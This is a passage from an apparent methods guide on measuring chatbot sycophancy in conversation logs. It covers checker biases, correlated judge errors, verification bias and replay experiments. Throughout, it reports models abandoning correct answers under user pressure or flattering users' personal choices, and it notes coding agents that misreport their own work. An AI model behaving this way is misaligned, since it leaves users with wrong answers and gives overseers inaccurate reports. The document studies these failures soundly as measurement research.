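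When the checker makes errors at the same rates for every model, comparisons between models still hold, but the measured differences shrink. Model B's true warranted share is 50%, and this checker would report 40%. Model A still looks better, but by 15 percentage points instead of 25.

But the checker's error rates are unlikely to be the same for every group of conversations. Suppose model A's users mostly discuss their own company's software, and the checker has so little information about it that it marks only 50% of the users who are right as right. It would then count 225 + 15 = 240 concessions as warranted, or 40%, and the two models would look equally good. Any comparison between products, languages or subjects has this weakness, so the analyst needs a validation sample from each group to measure the checker's error rates.

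A "cannot tell" verdict avoids some of these errors, but dropping the unresolved cases can bias the estimate. Suppose the checker gives no verdict on 180 of the 450 right users and 30 of the 150 wrong ones, and judges all the others correctly. Among the resolved cases, 270 of 390 concessions (69%) were warranted, which is still below the true value of 75%. A range would be more honest. The warranted share is 45% if none of the unresolved users were right and 80% if all of them were. This range is wide, but it contains the true value.

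### Noisy users or a biased judge?

The analyst could try to avoid the bias by trusting users more, for instance by treating a correction as probably true whenever the checker is unsure. Whether this is wise depends on how good real feedback is, which Liu and colleagues judged less favorably than Don-Yehiya and colleagues did.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had received negative feedback, once using the feedback and once from the original request alone. A reward model, trained to score answers, then compared the two versions. On conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it scored the version written with feedback higher 48% of the time when its input included the feedback, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

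Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Using the feedback, rather than writing answers from scratch, usually helped on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Mistral 7B, trained on conversations from WildChat, scored 31.8 on WildBench when the answers used the feedback and 51.7 when they were written from scratch. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

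The two teams agree that automated judges usually score strong models' revisions higher when they were made without feedback, but disagree about why. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and the judges miss the improvement. Their planted errors show convincingly that this can happen, and the objection applies to Liu's reward model and to the GPT-4 judge that scored both benchmarks. But a general bias against feedback doesn't easily explain why the same judge gave higher scores on one benchmark and lower scores on the other.

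Part of the conflict arises because the two teams used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed messages that expressed only the user's preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, and kept 47.9% of the real feedback. Liu and colleagues used negative feedback of every kind. Accurate corrections can be very useful even if most feedback is of other kinds.

Neither study tested whether real users are usually right. The corrections to planted errors were true by design, and neither team checked the facts behind real users' corrections. So when a checker disagrees with a user, an analyst has no general reason to assume that either is mistaken, and the figures of 34% and 54% don't justify overruling the checker.

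### Adding more checkers

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because strong models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

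The team converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so a unanimous verdict from three companies' best models is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

With the same correlation, a checker that is accurate overall can do badly on disputes. Suppose the chatbot and the checker each get 8% of claims wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The checker is then wrong about 60% of the time when the chatbot is wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), but only about 3.5% of the time when the chatbot is right. It would judge 40% of right users and 3.5% of wrong ones to be right, so the estimated warranted share for model A would be about 31%.

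That calculation is pessimistic, because the judges in the experiment compared whole answers, and a checker that can search, or that is shown the correct answer as one of its two options, should do better. But it shows why a checker's overall accuracy, here 92%, is a poor guide to its performance on the disputes in which the user was right. The 40% is also close to the share of correct rival answers that GPT-4.1 accepted when judging its own mistakes.

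Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But for the strongest models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same average correlation between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). A different type of system may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built only to give yes-or-no probabilities, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one such model's confident errors.

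Small open models make different mistakes from large ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. Adding five of them to six strong judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of the three strong models from different companies.

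Search should reduce the number of shared errors, since it gives the checker information that the chatbot lacked, but it doesn't eliminate them. Walters and colleagues found that other models that searched a saved set of results were more likely to fail on questions that Luna had failed with its own web search. For seven types of failure, the odds were 1.8 to 6.5 times as high.

Comparing checkers' answers is probably most useful for finding disputes that a human needs to review. If two models from different companies disagree about the date of the bridge, at least one is wrong, unless both dates are defensible. If they agree, the analyst learns fairly little about errors that all such models share.

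### Checkers that give users too much credit

The opposite bias appears when the checker responds to how a user argued. Kim and Khashabi's models were most easily persuaded by a casual, confident assertion with no reasoning. Told "The answer should be C," they adopted 92.9% of the right rival answers and 75.7% of the wrong ones. A checker that reads the original messages could be swayed in the same way by a confident user, or by one who writes well and argues at length.

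Suppose such a checker judges 96% of right users and 60% of wrong users to be right. For model A, it would label 432 + 90 = 522 concessions as warranted, a share of 87%. The report would show 78 capitulations instead of 150. The missing ones would mostly involve persuasive users, where an analyst might most want to know whether the chatbot gave in.

Errors in the two directions can also cancel. A checker that judges 90% of the 450 right users and 30% of the 150 wrong ones to be right counts 405 + 45 = 450 warranted concessions, which is the true number. But 90 of its 600 labels are wrong, and the total would be wrong too for a model with a different mix of right and wrong users. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

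Blinding and rewriting should remove most of this bias, and the analyst can test whether they have. The program takes a few hundred disputes and writes each user's claim twice, once flatly and once with the confidence or claimed expertise of the original message. If the checker's verdicts change between the two versions, it is responding to tone. The analyst doesn't need to know the correct answers, so the test works even on disputes that nobody can settle.

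Search can reintroduce the bias in another form. Many mistaken users repeat something they read online, and a popular misconception may be easier to find than its correction. A checker that counts matching pages will judge these users correct. Requiring it to prefer primary records, such as the council's minutes for the bridge, helps where they exist.

### Facts that changed after the conversation

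Logs are often months or years old by the time anyone studies them, so a checker may judge an old dispute by newer facts. Suppose that in January a chatbot gives the toll on the Westerby bridge as $1, the user correctly says it is $2, and the chatbot concedes. In June the council raises the toll to $3. A checker that searches in December finds the new price and reports that both sides were wrong, so the warranted concession is not counted.

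The reverse can happen when the checker's information is older than the conversation. If a user in May 2026 told a chatbot that Enrique Lores was the CEO of PayPal, and the chatbot dropped its answer of Alex Chriss, the concession was warranted. A checker that relied on its memory, or on the same outdated article that misled Luna, would label it a capitulation. Users often have newer information about recent changes than models do, so this is another way the checker undercounts the times users were right.

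Attaching the conversation's date to both claims solves much of this, provided the checker is told to judge what was true on that date. For prices, officeholders and software, the checker should look for sources that describe the situation at the time, including archived web pages. It should still consider later sources, because the best source on when a bridge opened may be a local history published after the conversation.

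## Restricting the study to questions with checkable answers

An analyst can settle some disputes without asking a language model who was right. A program can redo a sum, run a piece of code or compare a student's answer with an answer key, and its result won't be affected by the chatbot's misconceptions. The checkable subset consists of disputes that can be settled this way or with a reliable reference work. Its labels are usually more accurate than those from a language model, but the subset is small and unusual, so findings from it are hard to generalize to the rest of the log.

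### Building the subset

The analyst should decide whether a dispute belongs in the subset from the disputed question alone, before running any test. If the analyst includes only disputes with a clear test result, the ones with missing files or obscure facts drop out unnoticed, and users may be right unusually often in those. The analyst should keep these disputes in the subset as unresolved. The subset also needs the pushbacks that the model resisted, because concessions alone can't show H or F.

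A program can check answers in arithmetic and algebra by calculation. Suppose a chatbot says that $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to $1,628.89 in ten years, and the user insists on $1,500. The program can extract the amounts and recalculate, but the first figure assumes compound interest and the second simple interest, and the question didn't specify which. In algebra, the program can substitute the chatbot's and the user's solutions into the equation, but both may fit, as 3 and −3 do for x² = 9. Recalculating also doesn't check whether the inputs are correct. If the account actually pays 4%, neither figure is any use to the user, and the program can't detect that from the log.

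The simplest disputes about code are about its behavior. If the user says that a function crashes on an empty list, a program can check this by calling the function with an empty list, provided the analyst has the right files and library versions. Checking whether the code does what the user asked for requires tests that cover the whole request.

Such tests often don't exist. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt programming tasks from real sessions with coding agents. In 57.9% of the tasks, the developer's final code changes included no test files, so the team had a model write tests. The team then examined 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, using a stronger model to judge which solutions were correct. The first drafts of the tests rejected 68% of the correct solutions by one coding model and 81% of those by another,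 often because they checked for incidental details of the original developer's code. After revision, the tests still rejected 34% and 49% of the correct solutions. They also accepted more incorrect solutions than before, rising from 8% to 24% for one model and from 12.5% to 30% for the other.

The 30 tasks were selected as difficult cases, so these error rates are probably higher than usual. But they show that running a test doesn't always settle a dispute. If a user's correct fix fails the test because it differs from what the test's author expected, the analyst will count a warranted concession as a capitulation. Checkers tend to make the same mistake.

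Whether developers kept an agent's code is also unreliable evidence of who was right in a disagreement, because a developer who wins the argument will naturally keep the result either way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log them, and linked the sessions to commits, the changes that developers save to a project. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, but the paper notes that this may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

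A later commit that undoes the change because it broke something is better evidence. A test run from the time of the dispute is also better, because the analyst doesn't have to rebuild the project to get it. *AgentLogs* (2026) links 635,886 agent sessions in public projects to the proposed code changes and to the projects' automated workflow runs, which often include tests.

For dates and other stable facts, the analyst looks up the answer in a reference chosen in advance. The question needs a single answer that hasn't changed since the conversation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 12,165 such questions in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, drawn from a collection of about 308,000 real Chinese search queries. An earlier project had kept only queries with an objective yes-or-no answer and a highly relevant page of evidence, and had taken the answer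 from that page. An answer key made this way repeats the page's errors, so if a council website confuses the bridge's opening with its later widening, the key will too.

Counting only concessions would miss some of the yielding in the same experiment. When users stated a false belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's answer and another 18.4% to "uncertain". The changes to "uncertain" aren't concessions, but they still leave the user without a correct answer.

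Tutoring exercises come with an answer key. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses 1,800 conversations between real students and an AI tutor on Khan Academy, a learning website, along with the math questions and records of the students' answers. The key settles disputes over the final answer, except when the student wrote it in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of ½, but it doesn't settle disputes over hints or intermediate steps. If the tutor withholds the answer, it hasn't taken a position that it could later abandon.

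Courses are useful here because many people work on the same problems. In the data behind *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), 203 students had 2,214 conversations with a GPT-4o-mini chatbot about just seven programming assignments. An instructor with good tests for those assignments could settle many disputes with little work.

### How much real traffic qualifies

*WildClaims* is the most detailed study of factual claims in ordinary conversations. A classifier labeled 79.6% of the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat as being about neither math nor code. Calculation or running code might help check the answers in the remaining fifth or so. The team sampled 3,000 of the conversations about neither math nor code and extracted 121,905 factual claims from the chatbot's replies.

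Most of these claims are unimportant, so *WildClaims* also estimates how many conversations contain a "check-worthy" claim, one worth verifying against an outside source. Two extraction methods gave conservative estimates of 18% and 51%, assuming that no conversation contains more than one claim. Estimates from an automatic classifier reached 76%. The range is wide partly because one method extracted nearly three times as many claims as the other. People also disagree about what is worth checking, with a kappa of 0.67 for claims from one method and 0.58 for claims from the other.

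Chatbot replies can contain factual claims even when nobody has asked for information. In one of the team's examples, a user asked how English knights and samurai would have got along in the 14th century, and the chatbot described an unwritten samurai code called Bushido. Depending on the extraction method, 41% or 58% of the replies to creative writing requests contained a check-worthy claim.

This helps explain why another study of WildChat seems to point the other way. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model labeled 75% of 500 queries as having more than one valid answer and more than 75% as underspecified. There are many good ways to write about knights in Japan, but a dispute about whether Bushido existed at the time still has an answer. The analyst should therefore classify the disputed claim rather than the user's original request.

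A check-worthy claim isn't necessarily checkable, since a source may not exist, and it isn't necessarily disputed. In *WildClaims*, 57% of conversations had only one exchange, so they contain no user reply that could raise an objection. Biswas and Lin looked at the user's next message and found that 75.3% of their pairs contained a reply to a checkable claim or a recommendation. This figure is too high for the present purpose because many recommendations have no correct answer. None of these studies measured the share of disputes that an analyst could settle.

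Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 11,260 recorded coding sessions for *SWE-Together* and ended up with 109 usable tasks, or 0.97%. They rejected sessions that had little back-and-forth, no identifiable public project, or a main result that depended on private credentials, live services or other things outside the code. Even among the remaining tasks, the developers' original code met the team's passing standard in only 73 of 93 cases, partly because the criteria included things that finished code can't show, such as explaining a change to the user.

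The yield also depends on what the tasks are for. Wu and colleagues obtained 48 tasks from an early release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions, and Lu and colleagues obtained 242 from the same release. Both teams were building benchmarks and needed a complete project that an agent could work on from the start. An analyst who only wants to know whether one function crashes needs much less, so the checkable share of coding disputes is probably well above these yields.

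Many coding disputes aren't about whether the code works. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions, all visible because the developer objected. Some breakdowns belonged to several categories. In 38.3% of them, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, such as an instruction to make only a minimal change, and in 27.0% it had misread what the developer wanted. Only 17.8% involved faulty code. Running tests would do little to settle disputes over misread requests. The log may settle disputes over explicit instructions, or over the agent's reports about its own work (22.6% of breakdowns), if it includes the relevant messages and commands.

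### Why checkable disputes are unusual

The checkable subset is not a good guide to the whole log because models yield more on some kinds of questions than on others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, published in October 2026, compared eight models on 200 questions of different kinds. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed the same position for three turns. On questions with a known answer, that position was always wrong. The table shows how often the model endorsed the user's position at the end, excluding conversations in which it had already done so before any pushback.

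| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a question about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that a single clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
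| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The kind of question predicted yielding much better than which model was tested, and the wording of the pushback hardly mattered. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* explains the pattern by how much work it takes the model to check the user's claim and, where checking is impossible, by whether training discourages agreement. The puzzles are good evidence for the role of checking because each pair of easy and hard questions was about the same puzzle, and all eight models yielded more on the hard question.

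An analyst who built the subset from dates and similar facts would therefore find almost no capitulation and conclude that the models were nearly equal. But their rates ranged from 38.6% (Grok 4.3) to 99.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) on personal choices, and from 0.4% (Grok 4.3) to 51.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on contested policy. The contrast between question types was even sharper with maximum reasoning, when GPT-5.6 Luna adopted none of the wrong answers to puzzles and equations but still endorsed 89.6% of the personal choices.

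Checkable questions still vary widely. Exam questions, for example, take more work to check than established facts, and several of the models that Basta and colleagues tested conceded to more than half of the users who got them wrong.

Some concessions on hard puzzles aren't sycophantic capitulation as defined here. A model adopted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles it could solve reliably, and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles it couldn't solve. When a model couldn't solve the puzzle, it usually had no correct answer to abandon, so most of those concessions replaced one error with another.

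The experiment is a limited guide to logs. The users followed a script, the models had no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), and the 25 personal choices all concerned mental health or well-being. The experiment also can't show how H varies, because the users who disputed known answers were never right. Still, the differences are too large to ignore, and they fit what Anthropic found in real conversations, where sycophancy was most common in discussions of spirituality and relationships, which are among the subjects where answers are hardest to check.

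Users also differ. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to install a logging tool and were mostly early adopters. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns, and the most common type was what Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker". A programmer who has just watched the code crash is also in a much better position to object than someone who half remembers a date. So p (the share of pushbacks from users who are right) is probably higher in disputes about code than elsewhere, and probably lower in disputes about famous dates, because the chatbot makes few mistakes there for users to correct.

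A difference in p between the checkable subset and the whole log can alone mislead the analyst, even if the model behaves identically in both. Suppose 200 of model A's 1,000 pushbacks are checkable, and users are right in 150 of them. With the usual H of 90% and F of 30%, the model concedes to 135 of the 150 right users and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The warranted share of concessions is 90% in the subset, compared with 75% in the whole log.

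The subset gives the correct H and F in this example, so these rates would be better to carry over than the warranted share. But that works only because the example holds them constant across all kinds of dispute, and the experiment shows that F can vary greatly.

### What the subset says about the rest

Now suppose the analyst sees only the checkable subset. Of model A's 600 concessions, 150 are checkable, and 135 of those were warranted. The analyst doesn't know how many of the other 450 were warranted, so the overall share could be anywhere from 22.5% (135 of 600) if none were to 97.5% (585 of 600) if all were. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

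Medical researchers have a similar problem when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 people who are scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

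Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But people with normal scans rarely had a biopsy, so most of the cancers that the scan missed are not in the data. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had no biopsy had cancer at the same rate as those who had one. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans, so the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

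In a chat log, a concession corresponds to an abnormal scan, and a user being right corresponds to cancer. H is then the share of cancers that the scan catches, and the warranted share is the share of abnormal scans where the patient has cancer, which doctors call the positive predictive value. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this value is unbiased if the scan result alone determines who gets a biopsy, but not if other information about the patient matters. Checking a dispute corresponds to doing the biopsy, and whether a dispute can be checked depends heavily on its topic, so the 90% can't simply be applied to all 600 concessions.

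The usual remedy is to sort concessions by topic and type of pushback, then assume that within each group, the same share of concessions is warranted in checkable and uncheckable disputes.

| | Checkable concessions | Of which warranted | Uncheckable concessions | Projected to be warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, user reports an error | 120 | 114 (95%) | 90 | 86 |
| Facts, bare objection | 30 | 21 (70%) | 360 | 252 |

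Adding the 135 known cases to the 338 projected ones gives 473 out of 600, or 79%. This is much closer to the true 75% than the raw 90% was, because code makes up most of the checkable concessions but only a fifth of the others.

The assumption can easily fail. Within the group of bare objections to facts, the checkable disputes are about things like the fall of the Berlin Wall, while the uncheckable ones are about small-town bridges or the user's own workplace. Users know a lot about their workplaces, so more of them may be right than the projection implies. But if these claims are also harder for the model to check, it may give way to more users who are wrong, and the log doesn't show which effect is larger.

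The estimate is also unreliable when few cases in a group can be checked. The projection for 360 concessions rests on only 30 checked cases, of which 21 were warranted. If 18 had been warranted, the overall estimate would be 72%, and with 24 it would be 85%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in the cancer example, where 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected figure from 57% to 77%. If a group has no checkable disputes, as is likely for advice about relationships, the analyst has nothing to project from.

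Relaxing the assumption and reporting a range is more honest. If, within each group, the warranted share could be up to 20 percentage points higher or lower among uncheckable disputes than among checkable ones, model A's overall share would lie between 64% and 92%. The 20-point limit is a judgment, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

The analyst can also compare disputes within the subset that were easy to settle with those that took a long search. If the warranted share changes steadily as checking gets harder, it probably continues to change among the disputes nobody could settle, and the assumption of equal shares is a poor one.

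### Disputes without a right answer

All these estimates assume that every uncheckable dispute has a right answer the analyst doesn't know, but many of these disputes may have no right answer. If someone asks whether to get a dog, no reference work could show that the chatbot's advice was correct, so a change in that advice can't be a warranted concession or a sycophantic capitulation in the sense used so far.

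This objection applies to some disputes, but fewer than it may seem. When a quantity is unknowable, the correct answer is that nobody knows it, so the analyst can mark a model as mistaken if it accepts the user's exact figure. Contested policy questions often contain factual parts. Whether a city should raise its minimum wage is partly a matter of values, but a dispute about what happened to employment after the last increase belongs in the checkable subset if good records exist.

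When a question has no right answer, the analyst has to ask whether the user gave the model a reason to change its position. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides this standard into two requirements. "Pressure independence" means the model gives the same answer whether or not the user asserts authority, as long as the evidence stays the same. "Evidence responsiveness" means the answer depends on the evidence. A model that ignores everything the user says meets the first requirement but fails the second, so a low rate of yielding doesn't show that a model meets both.

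Suppose the chatbot advises against the dog because the user works long hours. The chatbot has a good reason to change its advice if the user replies that a retired neighbor would look after the dog during the day, but not if the user only writes, "I think you're wrong, it's a great idea." Li and colleagues designed their definition of sycophancy to work without a factual error, and a judge could use it to distinguish these two replies. The judge should also separate agreement from kindness, as the *FIGS* benchmark does by scoring unwarranted agreement apart from genuine empathy. A chatbot can say it understands how much the user wants a dog without saying the plan is wise.

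Personal choices are still hard to judge by this standard, because what the user wants is relevant. Someone who insists on getting a dog has shown how much it matters to them, which is a reason to get one. So the 77% for personal choices can't all count as sycophancy. Replies can also be ambiguous. In the human check of that experiment's labels, the only two clear disagreements with the automated judges were over replies like "it is your call, go ahead", which could be either permission or a recommendation.

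Concessions judged by reasons and concessions judged by facts are different quantities, so their sum would have no clear meaning. The analyst should report the two counts separately and leave disputes without a right answer out of the warranted share. There may be many such disputes, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 47.9% of real feedback would apply to every user. If 100 of model A's 450 uncheckable concessions came from such disputes, the warranted share of its remaining 500 concessions would lie between 27% and 97%.

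## Replaying the conversation and reading the model's internal activity

An analyst who can't establish who was right can still use evidence from the model alone to investigate why it changed its answer. In a replay, the analyst reruns a logged conversation with one change, such as removing or reversing the user's objection, and checks whether the model still changes its answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its internal activity as it processes the objection. These methods can show that pressure from the user caused a concession, but the user may still have been right.

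### Four replays of one conversation

Suppose again that the chatbot says the bridge opened in 1932, the user writes "No, it was 1934," and the chatbot concedes. The analyst should first rerun the conversation unchanged, perhaps 20 times, because a model's replies vary and the logged concession may have been a fluke. Four changes to the conversation are then worth trying.

The simplest test is to ask the original question again several times. If the chatbot nearly always answers 1932, it gave up a settled answer. If its answers are scattered across the early 1930s, 1932 was close to a guess. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because telling the model to disregard the dispute leaves those messages in its input. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests deleting the user's pressure separately from telling the model to ignore it.

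The analyst can also replace the objection with a neutral "Please check your answer." If the chatbot then changes its answer to 1934, it didn't need the user's claim and probably found the mistake itself. The wording has to be mild, because "Are you sure?" already expresses doubt.

The analyst can also have the user assert a different date with equal force: "No, it was 1936." A model that accepts 1936 as readily as 1934 is responding to the contradiction, whatever the date. If it accepts only 1934, something in its training probably supports that date. When a question has only two sides, the analyst can have the user take the opposite side and check whether the model follows.

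Finally, the analyst can keep the argument but remove the user as its source. If the user mentioned a plaque that reads 1934, the analyst can put the same sentence in an unsigned note. If the user objected without giving an argument, the analyst can present just the rival date, as in "Another answer to this question is 1934."

The table shows invented results for two users, one who only objects and one who cites the plaque. Each number is how many of 20 runs ended with the chatbot adopting the proposed date (1934 or 1936).

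| Version of the conversation | Bare objection | Objection citing the plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 19 |
| Original question asked afresh | 1 | 1 |
| "Please check your answer" | 2 | 2 |
| User asserts 1936 instead | 17 | 18 |
| Argument or rival date kept, user removed | 4 | 17 |

The chatbot rarely arrives at 1934 by itself, so in both cases the user's message caused the concession. With the bare objection, the rival date had little effect when it didn't come from the user, and the chatbot accepted other dates too, as we'd expect if it was yielding to pressure. With the plaque, the argument was enough even when it didn't come from the user, so the concession was based on reasons. Accepting a plaque that reads 1936 isn't suspicious here, because the model has no information about which date is on the plaque. Swapping the claim is therefore informative mainly for bare objections.

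Only large differences in such a table are meaningful, because with 20 runs a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

The table doesn't show when the bridge opened. If it opened in 1934, even the concession to pressure was warranted. If it opened in 1932 and the plaque commemorates the later widening, the chatbot had a good reason to accept 1934 but still got the date wrong.

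### Arguments without a user behind them

A model that still changes its answer after the analyst removes the user may not be weighing the argument well. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?* with 2,052 exam questions from MMLU. They had each of seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers. In a fresh session, they asked a model a question. If it answered correctly, they showed it one of these arguments, introduced only as reasoning for another choice, and had it answer again.

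Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and the most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5%. Ten-sentence arguments were only slightly more effective on average than one-sentence arguments (50.2% versus 48.4%), although two small Qwen models gave in about 10 percentage points more often to the longest ones. When arguments were swapped between models, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%.

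So the last row of the bridge table would mean little for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts nearly any argument, but more for Qwen3.5-35B. An analyst can check whether a model also accepts bad arguments by replaying the conversation with an equally fluent argument for a date that is certainly wrong.

The stated source of an argument also affects how often models flip. Every model flipped more often when the researchers told it that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, and the increase for Qwen3.5-4B was 18.7. An analyst who removes the user as the source therefore shouldn't substitute another source that could also sway the model. *Reset Is Not Recovery* uses "a previous user" in one of its controls, which is weaker than direct advocacy but still refers to a person.

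*Who Flips?* never tests the same argument presented as a user's own opinion, so it can't show how much a user's backing adds to the argument's effect. Every argument also supported a wrong answer, so the flip rates don't show whether the stable models would have accepted a good argument.

The study also found two signs that can be read without a replay. Models flipped more often when their first answer contained more hedging, and replies that abandoned that answer contained about six times as many phrases like "upon reconsideration" as replies that kept it. An analyst who has only the text could use hedging as a rough substitute for asking the question afresh, but the evidence is a correlation from exam questions, and a model can easily produce a confident tone.

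### Questions without a right answer

Replays also work when there is no fact to look up, because the model's usual answer can be the reference point. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, call their version Contrastive Anchor Probing. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday practices, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad. Each model answered each question 30 times, and the team kept a topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed, using that majority view as the model's "anchor". In a new conversation, the user then expressed the opposite preference without giving a reason and asked the same question another 30 times.

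The models kept a firm anchor on about 95% of topics, so the filter removed little. The share of replies that reversed the anchor ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. It also varied by subject, from 7% for the environment to 39% for education.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a reversal can only reflect sycophancy, since the topics have no right answer and the user supplies no new information. That claim seems too strong for personal choices, where what the user wants is relevant. Reversals were more common on consumer choices (31%) and relationships (32%), where preferences matter most, than on civic norms (14%). If a model calls cleaning up after pets bad because the user dislikes doing it, sycophancy is a much safer explanation.

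Gemini 3 Flash's results also depended heavily on the study design. It had the lowest reversal rate here, where users stated a preference once, but endorsed nearly every personal choice in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, where users insisted for three turns. Jiang and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's preference and to write as if answering a neutral question, which may have made some of them less deferential.

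The most useful part of the method for logs is the 80% rule. An analyst could count a concession as a possible capitulation only if the chatbot gives its original answer in at least 80% of fresh attempts. This would exclude answers that were close to guesses, but not stable mistakes, which a model can repeat 30 times out of 30.

### Comparing a change of belief with Bayes' rule

The replays described so far record only whether the answer changed. *BASIL* measures how far the model's stated probability moved and compares that shift with the one the model's own estimates imply.

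For the bridge, the procedure would go like this. The model puts the chance that the bridge opened in 1934 at 10%. It puts the chance of a plaque reading 1934 at 90% if the bridge opened that year and 5% if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the bridge opened in 1934, given the plaque:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 67%

Next, the model outputs its own probability that the date is 1934 for three versions of the prompt. The first mentions only the plaque, the second adds that a named stranger believes the date is 1934, and the third attributes that belief to the user instead. If the answers are 65%, 70% and 90%, the model handles the plaque sensibly, but the user's opinion raises its probability by 25 points and the stranger's by only 5.

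*BASIL* applied this to predictions about how conversations would end and to judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable. When the user expressed a belief, GPT-4o mini's log odds shifted by 0.398, but a stranger's belief accounted for 0.323 of that. Only 0.075 was specific to the user, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52%. Without the stranger as a control, an analyst who only removed the user's opinion would have attributed the whole shift to deference to the user. For Llama 3.2 3B, the stranger's opinion had almost no effect and the user's added 0.624, enough to move 50% to about 65%. These user effects may be too low, since mentioning only one stranger's opinion can hint at what the user thinks.

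The comparison with Bayes' rule is harder to interpret. A user's agreement raised the model's estimate, which moved it further from the Bayesian value if it was already too high and closer if it was too low. Mistral 7B clearly deferred to users, yet its average error was slightly smaller when they expressed a belief. A model can therefore be sycophantic even when its estimate fits Bayes' rule.

The Bayesian value takes account of the plaque but gives the user's opinion no weight, although even a bare objection can be some evidence. The result also depends on how researchers ask for the probabilities. The average error was 0.430 when they asked a model how many times out of ten it would predict an outcome, and 0.306 when they asked for a probability directly.

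### From the cause to the warranted share

Replays can show that pressure caused a concession without showing whether the concession was warranted. Model B, for example, concedes to 60% of users whether they are right or wrong. If it never changes an answer when someone neutrally asks it to check, replays would correctly attribute all 600 of its concessions to the users' pressure, even though 300 of them would be warranted.

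Swapping the user's claim can still narrow the possibilities for a log as a whole. If the analyst replaces the user's date with an arbitrary third date, the new claim is almost always wrong. The rate at which the model accepts such claims therefore estimates F without fact-checking, provided the analyst measures it on all pushbacks and not only the ones the model conceded to.

Suppose model A accepts 30% of the swapped claims but conceded to 60% of the real claims. Some of the real users must have been right, or the two rates would be the same. Even if the model conceded to every user who was right, at least 43% of users must have been right for the rate to reach 60%, so at least 71% of the concessions were warranted. The true share is 75%. For model B, both rates are 60%, so the warranted share could be anything from zero to 100%.

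This lower limit depends on how plausible the swapped claims are, because an arbitrary date is easier to reject than a plausible mistake. If model A accepted only 20% of the swapped claims but conceded to real mistaken users 30% of the time, the calculated minimum would be 83%, which is above the true share. More plausible swaps would help, but they are also more likely to be true.

### Reconstructing the original conditions

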